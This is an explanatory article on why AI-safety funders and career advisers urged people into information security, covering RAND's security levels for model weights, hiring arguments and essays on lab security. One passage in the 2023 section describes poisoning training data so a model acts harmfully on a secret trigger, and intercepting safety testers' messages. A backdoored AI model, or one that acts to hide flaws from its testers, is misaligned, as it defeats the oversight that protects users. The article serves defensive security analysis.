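# The AI safety community's push to build information security expertise

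## What is information security, and who urged people into it for the sake of AI safety?

Information security, or infosec, means protecting information and the systems that hold it from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, alteration or destruction. Banks, hospitals and governments have long employed people to do this. From about 2019, a loose community of funders, career advisers and writers who feared catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence began urging people to learn information security, and urging those who already knew it to work on AI. They expected thieves, some working for governments, to target frontier developers (also called AI labs), the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They thought a thief might well be less careful with the technology than the company that built it.

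The definition above follows the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011), and NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same wording in its glossary. It names three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that the right people can use it when they need it. Stealing a copy of an AI model breaches the model's confidentiality, while slipping corrupted examples into training data breaches the data's integrity. The people who urged others into security careers were worried about both, but theft was their first concern.

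### Why a trained model is an unusual thing to guard

A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. The developer pays for the training that adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, but anyone who copies them can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting weights because nearly all the money spent making a model goes into producing them. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at a cost RAND estimated to be under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text, with a thousand making about 750 words). At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for models from 2023, but they show how much a thief saves by stealing the weights and paying only to run the model.

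The owner of a stolen file still has the original, so they may not notice the theft, and they can't get the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers on its own service, but it can't do either when a copy of the model runs on someone else's computers.

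How quickly a thief could copy a model depends on its size. In its introduction to a podcast interview with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours described models of perhaps a few gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, and imagined a theft that took two seconds. RAND put GPT-4 in the terabytes, roughly a thousand times larger, and said that defenders have a better chance of spotting or blocking such a large transfer. By RAND's numbers, the two-second theft doesn't fit the models that people worried about most.

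A developer can't keep a model's weights offline, because customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour. But hardly anyone needs to read the weights, so the developer can put them behind an interface that answers questions without revealing them. Know-how is much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), looked at the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. These sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation.

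### From hobbyists to states

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. It sorted attacking operations into five classes and described a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and money | What the matching defence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
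| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Standard commercial security products, a second check at login, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, compulsory outside reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
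| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The budget grows a millionfold from top to bottom, and the methods change too. Against the first two classes, a company mostly needs to take ordinary security measures without leaving gaps. At SL3 the defender has to assume that the attacker is already inside, as an employee or through an employee's laptop, so the work shifts to limiting who can access the weights and how. State services have stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, so a defender at SL4 stops relying on any single piece of software and moves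 the most important limits into hardware. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company could defend itself well against criminals without ever having considered those eight. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

These levels are based on expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people and combined their estimates into rough averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The case for the push relies on the highest levels, where the evidence is weakest.

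### What a security team does

*Structuring the Chief Information Security Officer Organization* (Allen, Crabb and colleagues, 2015), a technical note from Carnegie Mellon University, sorts information security work into four functions: preventing intrusions, watching for them, responding to them, and governing the whole effort. Companies divide these functions among specialist teams, and Anthropic's job notices give a fair idea of how an AI developer does this.

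Security engineers build the protections. They set the security requirements for new systems, control who can log in to what, and check software before it goes into use. Anthropic has advertised for a manager to design controls for model weights, customer data and training datasets. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants, also lists managing the identities and access of AI agents that work on their own for hours, a task that a bank's security team would not have had in 2015. The guide is on a general web host and may not be official.

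People who work in detection and response assume that some attacks will get through. Analysts collect records of activity from networks, applications and doors, and sort real alarms from false ones. When an alarm is real, responders contain the damage, restore the systems and work out what happened, sometimes with the police.

Compliance staff turn laws, contracts and industry standards into specific controls, then audit those controls to see whether they work. An AI developer may also have its own public promises to keep. For instance, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do.

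Physical security covers guards, locks and visitors, since someone who can walk up to a server has less need to hack it. At Anthropic, the security department also protects executives. Insider-threat teams deal with people who already have authorized access. Anthropic's investigators review alerts, interview employees and work with the legal and personnel departments. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

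Companies also pay people to attack them. Penetration testers look for ways in, and a "red team" imitates a realistic adversary over a longer campaign. RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for an elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code. By SL4, the testers try to steal the model weights.

The chief information security officer, or CISO, is responsible for all of this. Databricks, a software company that hosted Jason Clinton as a conference speaker, describes him, Anthropic's first CISO, as guiding strategy across detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. A CISO decides how to allocate money and staff, what to contract out, and which risks to fix first given how much risk the company is willing to bear. One such decision is how many employees can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number in the low tens, while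 others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Each person removed makes theft a little harder but may slow someone's research. The CISO has to choose a number and keep to it when colleagues complain, and RAND's benchmark for SL4 accordingly requires a security team with the authority to refuse compromises. Besides technical skill, this takes standing within the company, which a career guide can't provide.

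### The community behind the push

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and follow the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members came to count global catastrophic risks (GCRs) among their top priorities. These are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. The two EA institutions most relevant here are Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the early work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours tells people which careers it thinks would do the most good, and also offers a job board and one-to-one calls to support that advice.

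Funding and careers advice are closely linked in this community. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), two staff members at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested that suitable readers consider security work and attached a form for anyone interested. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours managed the form, and some staff at both organisations could read the answers, so a reader could quickly come to the attention of both a careers adviser and a funder. One commenter credited the post with his application for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, where he already worked.

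Smaller channels also encourage people to enter the field. The movement's own website has advertised a post at Anthropic, *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence*. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) suggests that readers who aren't suited to the work tell a friend who might be. The groups involved also overlap, and RAND's 2024 study thanks both Clinton and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for their help.

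The push had four strands, and they need separate accounts because they leave different evidence behind:

- Career advice told people whether to enter security and how, through published reviews, job boards, calls and conversations at conferences.
- Essays argued that security mattered for AI safety in the first place, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.
- Grants paid for people to change careers and for organisations to train them. By 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI security* was sending readers to Coefficient Giving for both kinds of money.
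- Training programmes taught the material. The same guide lists research fellowships and a week-long AI security bootcamp.

People persuaded by an essay are harder to trace than those who received a grant or joined a training programme, because nobody keeps a list of them. The evidence is mostly testimony, such as that of the Google commenter or of *we need non cybersecurity people too*, written by a mentor who has advised effective altruists at conferences for several years. The mentor used to reassure people in IT that they didn't need to retrain as machine learning researchers. After the community turned its attention to security, people commonly asked how to retrain for that instead, and the mentor began to warn of an oversupply. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the message reached people who were choosing a career. It doesn't show whether AI developers hired them.

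The timeline sets the main steps of the push beside RAND's work and one important hire.

- **February 2018:** Open Philanthropy begins looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funds.
- **June 2019:** Zabel and Muehlhauser publish their call for security careers.
- **December 2019:** A Facebook group opens for effective altruists interested in security careers.
- **2022:** A member of Anthropic's security team and an AI governance researcher publish an essay asking the community to prioritise security.
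- **April 2023:** 80,000 Hours makes information security a priority career path.
- **April 2023:** Clinton joins Anthropic as its first CISO after more than a decade at Google.
- **2024:** RAND publishes its five security levels for model weights.
- **2026:** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to know-how.
- **Mid-2026:** 80,000 Hours advises experienced security professionals to start applying for AI security jobs right away.

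## Why did Open Philanthropy staff call for security careers in 2019?

Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and still hadn't found one sixteen months later. Zabel and Muehlhauser drew on this experience in their June 2019 post, where they suggested that some people who already worried about catastrophe should consider becoming the kind of security expert Open Philanthropy had been unable to hire. They were giving their own views, not an official position.

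### The argument about AI

Their case for security work at AI developers has four steps:

1. As AI improves, states and other attackers will try harder to steal from the leading projects.
2. A theft could put powerful AI in careless or malicious hands, and could make a race between developers more dangerous.
3. Highly skilled security teams can lower that risk.
4. People who care about global catastrophe will be scarce on those teams unless some of them train for the work.

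Zabel and Muehlhauser cited no incidents or data to show that states would attack or that theft would do so much harm. As far as they knew, these views were common among people who had studied advanced AI for several years, though those people disagreed about the details. They wrote about stolen "AI-related intellectual property" in general, while RAND singled out model weights five years later.

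A less obvious danger than a careless thief is that fear of theft can lead developers in a race to rush. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to test a new system for six months before release. If its managers expect somebody to steal the system during those six months, they may lose their lead by waiting, so they have a reason to cut the tests short. If they trust their security, they can wait. Zabel and Muehlhauser make this point in a footnote, without numbers like these, but it may be the best part of their case, because good security then gives developers more time for safety work even if nobody ever tries to steal the system.

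The argument assumes that the leading developer is more careful than anyone who would steal from it. Zabel and Muehlhauser didn't defend that assumption, and someone who thinks the leading developers are reckless will find the argument less convincing.

It's also unclear whether skilled people can stop a state. Zabel and Muehlhauser warned about what would happen without expert teams, but that warning doesn't establish how well such teams would do. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 follow-up to the 2019 post, Ladish and Heim treated this as a question the community still had to answer. They wrote that if nobody can secure the development of advanced AI, many possible strategies for aligning it are no longer available.

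The claim about scarcity fits at least one practitioner's recollection. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, someone who entered AI security in 2020 recalls that most security people they knew doubted AI would change their field much, and that effective altruists didn't yet consider AI security part of AI safety.

Zabel and Muehlhauser had research in mind as well as jobs protecting a company. Security experts could study the effects of AI automating hacking and defence. Some researchers thought this automation might transform the world before AI reached human-level generality. Security experts could also work on cryptography that lets rival projects or states check whether they are keeping their promises to each other. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer might one day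 use such methods to show how it was using its computers without revealing its secrets.

### The argument about biology

The other half of the case was about desk research on biological threats. Someone who looks for gaps in a country's defences against disease, in order to close them, produces a list that would be useful to an attacker. Zabel and Muehlhauser said that worries about this kind of information leaking were already hampering research by Open Philanthropy and its grantees.

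They expected states to be the main problem in biosecurity too. Conversations with people in national security had helped persuade them that some governments were probably running bioweapons programmes, and they feared that advances in synthetic biology would make such programmes more attractive. The same governments were the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, so a small think tank with far less money than an AI developer might need protection from an intelligence service. One commenter added that somebody should secure the machines that make DNA, in case an attacker hijacked them to produce a dangerous organism.

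### Sixteen months without a hire

Open Philanthropy wanted to hire a security expert to work out which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees implement them, and build a field of people doing similar work. Candidates and senior security professionals repeatedly told the funder that it was a "seller's market". Talented experts could choose among jobs that paid six to seven figures and often involved running large teams on interesting projects.

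The job Open Philanthropy offered would probably bring less prestige than one at a large technology company and do less for the holder's later career. Its mix of duties also didn't match a familiar title such as security analyst or CISO, which made it less attractive to cautious candidates.

The funder's staff also had little background in security, so they found it hard to attract and judge candidates. They were wary of giving a new person sensitive information and knowledge of the weak points in other organisations' systems. They feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with whoever the funder hired, despite misgivings.

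Some of these reasons also apply to AI developers, who compete for the same people. But a well-funded developer can offer a recognised job title, high pay and a project that other engineers admire, and it has no grantees to pressure. Most of the reasons explain why a grantmaker couldn't hire a roving security adviser, and are much weaker evidence that a large AI company would have the same trouble.

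### A "security officer"

The post puzzled one reader who had hired security consultants a couple of times. The reader had found this challenging, but no more so than hiring usually is, and guessed that $200 an hour or more would be enough to hire someone competent to secure a company's cloud servers. The reader asked whether Open Philanthropy really found it hard to hire ordinary security staff.

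Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind someone similar to what companies sometimes call a "security officer". This person would think through how a state might target a particular organisation, build partly custom defences, ask the staff how much inconvenience they could tolerate, and train them. The officer could probably contract out the routine technical work. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they hadn't met its needs. It had also struggled to find experienced people who readily adapted their usual methods to its unusual threats.

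Jarrah, a forum member with experience of security contractors, gave two examples of this problem in a later discussion. An organisation with altruistic goals told its contractors that it cared more about its mission than money, but they still wrote policies warning staff not to lose the company a sale. Jarrah also asked the CISO of a large technology company about the damage that a leak from an AI startup could do to the world. One of the CISO's suggestions was that AI labs should buy cyber insurance, which would compensate only the lab. Jarrah thought the CISO was unused to considering harms beyond the company, rather than callous.

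These stories help explain why the search failed, but they aren't clear evidence for training newcomers. Jarrah also pointed out that people with this kind of judgement tend to be senior, while effective altruists tend to be early or midway through their careers. And the CISO conceded the point about insurance once Jarrah explained it. It may be quicker to teach a security expert about catastrophic risk than to train someone already worried about that risk to the same level in security.

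One commenter on the 2019 post thought it might be worth trying to win over people already far along in security, because they suspected that a security career is a less reliable way to get good at security than a machine learning career is to get good at machine learning. But many of the security people this commenter knew thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks.

### How many jobs, and how to get one

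Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on global catastrophic risk, mostly on AI, probably had demand in 2019 for about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people in ten years. They called it at least "plausible" that demand would exceed 75 by then, if advanced AI projects grew and the attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

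The estimates are for roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser didn't say whether those roles include every security engineer at an AI developer, which makes it much harder to judge whether the forecasts came true.

Even 75 jobs is a small number to plan careers around, and this had been the main objection in earlier conversations. Zabel and Muehlhauser granted that there would probably be fewer such jobs than equally valuable ones in AI policy. But few people were focused on catastrophic risk, and few of those would suit security work. Even if many of them took it up, there might not be enough to fill the jobs.

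The recommended route was to train in a top industry team, for example at Google, or "maybe" in a government agency such as the NSA in the United States or GCHQ in Britain. Commenters debated the government option. One, who had run security at a startup, expected junior government jobs to offer less flexibility and poorer mentoring. This commenter wanted newcomers to respond to real attacks, practise attacking systems, and learn to persuade non-technical colleagues to accept security measures. One author mostly agreed, but noted that a security clearance might give someone access to classified knowledge about defending against attacks by states. Another commenter recommended government contractors, which pay better and can also get their staff clearances.

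Anyone who trained and then failed to find a job reducing catastrophic risk would still have a well-paid profession. The seller's market that had frustrated Open Philanthropy would work in the newcomer's favour. (It would also keep making the newcomer offers from banks and technology companies. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people who cared about catastrophe would mind the drawbacks of the odder jobs less.)

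The Open Philanthropy staff warned that they expected the training to be very challenging, didn't know how many people would complete it, and hadn't investigated the path in much depth. They thought it was most promising for people who already had a technical background and could keep secrets for long periods. They advised against switching for anyone who couldn't accept the risk of not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. 80,000 Hours was only considering research on the path then, and didn't make the path a priority until April 2023.

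The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in *EA Forum Prize winners for June 2019* (2019) that the post had won first place and $999, which Zabel and Muehlhauser asked CEA to donate. One critic called the post an organisational announcement that had drawn attention because Open Philanthropy staff wrote it. A judge replied that their employer had played at most a small part in his vote and that he liked career ideas few people had considered, especially ones that might employ many effective altruists. The critic then partly retracted the complaint. Still, readers choosing a career had good reason to care who wrote the post, because a funder that says it can't find security people is also indicating what it might fund.

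### When does a motivated hire do more good?

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's own contribution is probably fewer than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients. Zabel and Muehlhauser accepted this point for security teams, writing that a team member could do a lot of good if that person was better than the likely replacement or understood the dangers of AI better.

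By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought people were giving too much weight to the idea that someone else would do a job if they didn't take it. If the best candidate turns a job down, the employer may not find anyone suitable at the same salary, or may have to hire someone much worse. Accepting the job also frees the person who would otherwise have got it to do something useful elsewhere.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs appear in a field when one more person offers to work in it. In the textbook model, the number is between zero and one, because the newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers go elsewhere. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to wages, the newcomer adds half a job. The model doesn't work for highly specialised posts that employers struggle to fill, as Open Philanthropy's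 vacancy seems to be. For those posts, the number is probably close to one.

*How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) uses a simple simulation to show how the gap between the best candidate and the next depends on how ability varies. If ability varies like height, the best two applicants in a large pool are typically only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If it varies more like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap between the best two can grow as more people apply, but the gap between the tenth and eleventh is only a twentieth as large. In that case, an exceptional head of security could be very hard to replace, while the last of ten engineers hired in one round probably wouldn't be. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which pattern fits real jobs, and found that employers' mistakes in judging applicants shrink the gaps.

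A made-up example combines the two considerations. Suppose an ordinary, experienced security expert would do 10 units of good a year in a certain job, where a unit is some fixed reduction in catastrophic risk. A motivated expert with the same experience would do 11, because they pay more attention to states, and a motivated newcomer with less experience would do 7. The difference a motivated hire makes is the good they do minus 10 times the chance that the employer would otherwise have hired the ordinary expert.

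| Who takes the job | 90% chance of an ordinary expert otherwise | 20% chance of an ordinary expert otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated, equally experienced (11 units) | 11 − 9 = 2 | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| Motivated, less experienced (7 units) | 7 − 9 = −2 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

With these numbers, the chance that the job stays empty matters much more than the motivated expert's extra unit. A newcomer does good by taking a job that nobody else wants, but does harm by taking a popular job from someone better.

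The result can change depending on what the displaced expert does next. If that expert would go on to do 5 units of good at another AI developer, the newcomer's −2 in the popular job becomes 2.5, since there's a 90% chance that such an expert exists. If the expert goes to a bank, the value stays at −2. The calculation should also subtract the good the motivated person would have done otherwise. For someone who could have done 3 units of good in AI policy, the 2 in the top left corner becomes −1.

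Nobody has measured the extra unit I gave the motivated expert, either. Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted that people focused on catastrophe would concentrate more on states and on problems specific to advanced AI, and would have more practice with forecasting and cost-benefit analysis. These guesses are reasonable, but they compare people with similar experience and talent, and most of the post's readers weren't yet security experts.

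An AI developer's security jobs may once have looked more like the right-hand column. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) recalled that when he and Heim wrote their 2022 essay, Anthropic's security team consisted of him and Ben Mann, both part-time. Without them, the company might have had no security team for a while. But a team can be that small because a young company hasn't yet tried hard to hire, and by April 2023 Anthropic had recruited a CISO from Google.

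## What did the essays of 2020 to 2023 say was wrong with security at AI labs, and were they right?

Almost three years passed between Zabel and Muehlhauser's post and Ladish and Heim's essay of May 2022. Most of the written arguments for better security at AI labs date from 2022 and 2023, with few from 2020 and 2021. Some of the best criticism is in readers' comments on the essays.

Ladish and Heim worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything the human brain can do. They thought building it safely would take extraordinary security, because an AI system has so many parts to attack and the attackers would include governments' best hackers.

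### The parts of a model and the people around it

Ladish and Heim used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as their example. The paper describing it had 31 authors. Each developer on a project like that has a laptop and needs some access to the model. Some computers collect and clean the training data, others train and test the model, usually in the cloud, and a public interface lets customers send it requests. Much of the software on these machines comes from outside the company. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker might find a flaw in any of these systems, or get in through a malicious browser plugin, an antivirus program that secretly copies files, or a carelessly configured cloud server.

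A developer can try to separate the parts so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the others, but Jeffrey Ladish said in his 2024 talk that this is quite difficult in practice.

He and Heim considered people the weakest part of most systems. An attacker can trick a developer into giving away a password, take over the phone number that receives the developer's login codes, or persuade a help desk to reset an account. Nova DasSarma, Ladish's colleague at Anthropic, said in her interview with 80,000 Hours that the people with the most access are often the hardest to fool, so an attacker may do better with someone in operations, or with a guard whose phone connects to the office wifi.

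The list explains why an AI lab is hard to protect, though nearly everything on it is also true of a large online shop. It isn't evidence that any lab was protecting itself badly.

### Why a state would attack

Ladish and Heim thought AI might soon give armies an advantage, and that labs held trade secrets a government might want for its own industries. They worried most that governments would begin to see AGI itself as strategically important, since military and intelligence officials could read the same arguments that had persuaded effective altruists.

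Ladish and Heim had a precedent for the military motive. Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs, according to a list of serious breaches Muehlhauser compiled. Ladish and Heim suggested that China might also want a language model for propaganda or a code-writing model for hacking. The commercial motive was weaker for AGI labs. AI companies had raised $216.6 billion, but Ladish and Heim could attribute only "at least a couple of billion" of that to companies specifically pursuing AGI.

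Ladish and Heim admitted that spies might ignore these labs if governments thought AGI was too far off to be useful. Governments choose targets based on what they believe is valuable, so they may try to steal a model that isn't valuable or overlook one that is. The drone thefts show that China stole from companies whose technology it recognised as military, but Ladish and Heim had no comparable evidence about how any government regarded language models in 2022.

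They also expected attacks on the labs' suppliers and on AI governance researchers, who may know about systems still in development. Ladish later gave the F-35 fighter as an example of an attack through suppliers. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, but China obtained many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors and using them to reach others.

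### Three precedents

To show how hard defence can be, Ladish and Heim described three recent attacks, none of them on an AI lab.

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. One version could take over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. The attackers sent the phone a message containing a file disguised as an image. When the phone opened the file, it ran a makeshift computer that the attackers had built out of operations on pixels. They could then read the owner's messages and record sound and video.

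The attack shows that a government can buy access to an ordinary phone for a few million dollars. That should worry a lab whose employees use their phones to log in, but access to a researcher's phone doesn't by itself give an attacker the model weights. DasSarma, who discussed the same attack, said that an organisation could have defended itself by giving phones no access to anything important, or by having no phones. She thought either would be very hard for an organisation above a certain size without a strong security culture.

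The 2020 hijacking of Twitter accounts took far fewer resources. Hackers, probably including teenagers, manipulated a few employees into giving up their credentials, used those credentials to reach Twitter's internal tools, and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others. A simple trick can evidently get past the security of a well-funded technology company when ordinary employees have access to powerful tools. How far this applies to an AI lab depends on how many of its employees can copy the model weights, which the lab can decide.

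The theft from Nvidia was the closest of the three to AI, because Nvidia designs the chips that many developers use for training. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, whose members may also have been teenagers, stole source code, information about graphics cards, and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Ladish said the group got in by deceiving people and then moved through the network, without using any zero-days. He and Heim feared that stolen chip designs would help less cautious developers catch up.

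DasSarma was less worried about the designs. A rival could already dissolve the casing of an Nvidia chip in acid and study the circuits under a microscope. Making a competitive chip also takes a factory, good software and very skilled engineers, and by the time a thief had all that, Nvidia would have moved on to something better. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, owned Nvidia shares and had noticed that the price didn't move when the news came out. Stolen model weights, however, are ready to use. So the Nvidia case is good evidence that a small group can steal a valuable company's files, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a stolen model would do.

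The two Anthropic colleagues also disagreed about whether better security would have helped. Ladish and Heim wrote that good practices could have stopped the attacks on Twitter and Nvidia, or at least made them much more expensive. DasSarma thought the Nvidia theft probably wasn't preventable at a company that size. If Ladish and Heim are right, a lab can gain a lot by hiring competent people to do familiar work. DasSarma's view suggests that a lab should expect some thefts to succeed and think harder about what it builds and where it keeps it.

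All three examples are failures because Ladish and Heim were looking for failures, and a list of break-ins can't show how often defenders succeed. In the interview, Wiblin mentioned some encryption keys that help run the internet. He had heard that they were kept in an underground vault that had armed guards and took six of nine keyholders to open. As far as DasSarma knew, nobody had ever stolen them. But the keys are easier to protect than a commercial model, because they are tiny and hardly anyone needs to use them, while customers use the model all day. Wiblin also suggested the NSA as an organisation that nobody seemed to have broken into, but a group called the Shadow Brokers had published a collection of the agency's hacking tools in 2016.

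### The view from inside Anthropic

DasSarma gave her interview in March 2022, about two months before Ladish and Heim published their essay. She was responsible for security and computing infrastructure at Anthropic, so she knew firsthand what a lab had to protect. She mostly discussed the trade-offs that any lab has to make and didn't list Anthropic's own weaknesses.

Stronger protection makes it harder for researchers to work quickly and share things. Software for the most sensitive military systems may be written in a sealed, guarded building where nobody can bring in a device or take out code. Developers there need local copies of all the documentation and software they would normally get online, and someone has to check that those copies are safe. DasSarma thought some AI systems seemed to be moving towards this kind of isolation, although a model that serves customers would still need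 a connection to the outside, ideally through a small, carefully checked piece of software.

Anthropic's existing measures were more ordinary. It gave employees laptops that it controlled, used a single login for many services, and checked people's identity at every step instead of trusting anyone on the office network. For model weights, DasSarma recommended limiting who has direct access and looking for odd behaviour. If all of a company's staff are in San Francisco, an attempt to open a file from Omaha should set off an alarm. Old versions of a model can go into encrypted storage that takes hours to open, which gives the company time to notice an unexpected request.

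She didn't think this would stop a determined thief. If Anthropic produced AGI "in our kitchen" at that point, she said, someone would steal it. She hoped that, with more time, developers could build systems using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program can't behave in certain unwanted ways. So far people had mostly managed this for small programs. She also thought computer security had improved over the years, largely because online commerce gave companies a reason to pay for it. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours was gloomier and called even the state of the art nowhere near good enough.

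Wiblin asked whether labs should avoid training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma agreed that poor security was a reason not to train them, but she expected people to build them anyway because their abilities are so attractive. She therefore wanted tools that could at least detect a theft in progress and contain it for longer. This is a practical answer for a security engineer, but it doesn't settle whether her own employer should build such models.

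DasSarma's most specific criticism of the industry concerned a danger from the models themselves. To test a model that writes code, a lab has to run the code, and it should do so in a "sandbox", a closed environment without network access. She said that a standard test environment had "pretty subpar" sandboxing practices. AI developers used this software, so her criticism is stronger evidence about the field than the Twitter attack is.

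### What the writers of 2023 added

In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky asked AI companies to go beyond the level of security that made commercial sense (*What AI companies can do today to help*, Cold Takes, 2023). He expected this to take years, so he wanted companies to hire people to experiment with unusual set-ups before anyone needed them, as well as people to handle everyday security. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* later presented him as believing that every good future relies on strong information security.

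Karnofsky said he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, beyond what profit required, though he chose not to. He also disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both. Readers may give his claim less weight for that reason, but it is still some evidence against the idea that all the labs were careless.

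A research agenda on "existential cybersecurity risks" followed on the EA Forum in August 2023. Its author called it brainstorming and ranked the theft of models and other sensitive data as the top priority, with insiders second. A spy or a single employee's mistake can harm a lab, so the author wanted research on hiring, training, access and staff satisfaction.

The agenda also covers attacks other than theft. A hacker could alter training data so that a model behaves harmfully when it receives a secret signal, or intercept messages between safety testers so that the lab never learns of a serious flaw. Both are plausible, but the author had no cases from a frontier lab to cite. The author thought companies published either vague accounts of their defences or nothing at all, so outsiders couldn't tell a careless lab from a careful one that kept its methods private.

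Another writer that year questioned whether anyone could secure a lab that relied on existing computers. Even perfect software is unsafe if the chip it runs on has a backdoor. Researchers had built seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security, and it withstood attacks by an expert team working for the US military's research agency. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves correctly, and manufacturers couldn't yet prove that at a competitive price. Most of the world's software also runs on older systems, which hardly anyone wants to replace. This makes the problem look less like neglect by AI companies in particular, since they had inherited insecure systems from everyone else.

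### Objections and replies

Many readers doubted that any company could keep out a major state. One commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay thought labs could stop most attackers, but the best-resourced states would always get the source code by recruiting an employee or tampering with a supplier. The commenter thought countries would need treaties or mutual threats instead. Ladish replied that an ordinary technology company couldn't keep those states out, but that an extraordinary effort might, and that this was worth testing.

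An engineer who had worked at two of the largest technology companies described what such an effort might involve. The lab would design, make and run its own hardware, and prove its own software correct. No single employee would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the number of spies who might plausibly work there. The engineer doubted that this was achievable. Both companies had settled for less. For instance, they trusted Intel and AMD not to have tampered with the processors they supplied.

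Imperfect security can still be useful. Ladish thought in 2024 that the best state hackers could break into almost any single target, but not all of them. A new zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop, and every use risks exposing it. A lab that is harder to break into may therefore drop down a state's list of targets. This helps less if a government makes AI its top priority, which is the situation Ladish and Heim feared.

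The engineer also worried that a careful lab may lose to a careless one, because security costs money and slows people down. Zabel and Muehlhauser had argued nearly the opposite, that a lab which trusts its security can take its time. Who is right depends on how the careless rival makes progress. Security slows a rival that relies on stealing more than it slows the lab, but if the rival does its own research, the lab bears the expense and delay of security and gains little extra time.

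Espionage might even make a race safer. If two countries each fear that the other is about to build AGI, and one learns from its spies that the other is years behind, it has less reason to cut corners on safety. Spies can also help check whether a country is keeping to a treaty. The commenter who raised this still thought better security would do more good than harm. A lab could guard its weights closely and still let outsiders verify its general progress, because knowing how far along a rival is doesn't require a copy of its model. However, a spy who gets in to check on progress may well steal the weights too.

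In 2022 it was also reasonable to doubt that labs had much worth stealing. They published detailed papers, and other people had already made open versions of GPT-3 and of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. A LessWrong commenter thought very little important research travelled between developers through espionage. Ladish agreed that leading labs published a lot, and thought many of them were irresponsible about it. But he expected them to publish less as their models became more powerful, and pointed out that OpenAI had at first held back the weights of GPT-2. DasSarma saw the same change in GPT-3, which customers could use online without receiving the weights or the code. This objection was strongest when Ladish and Heim wrote, and got weaker as labs released less.

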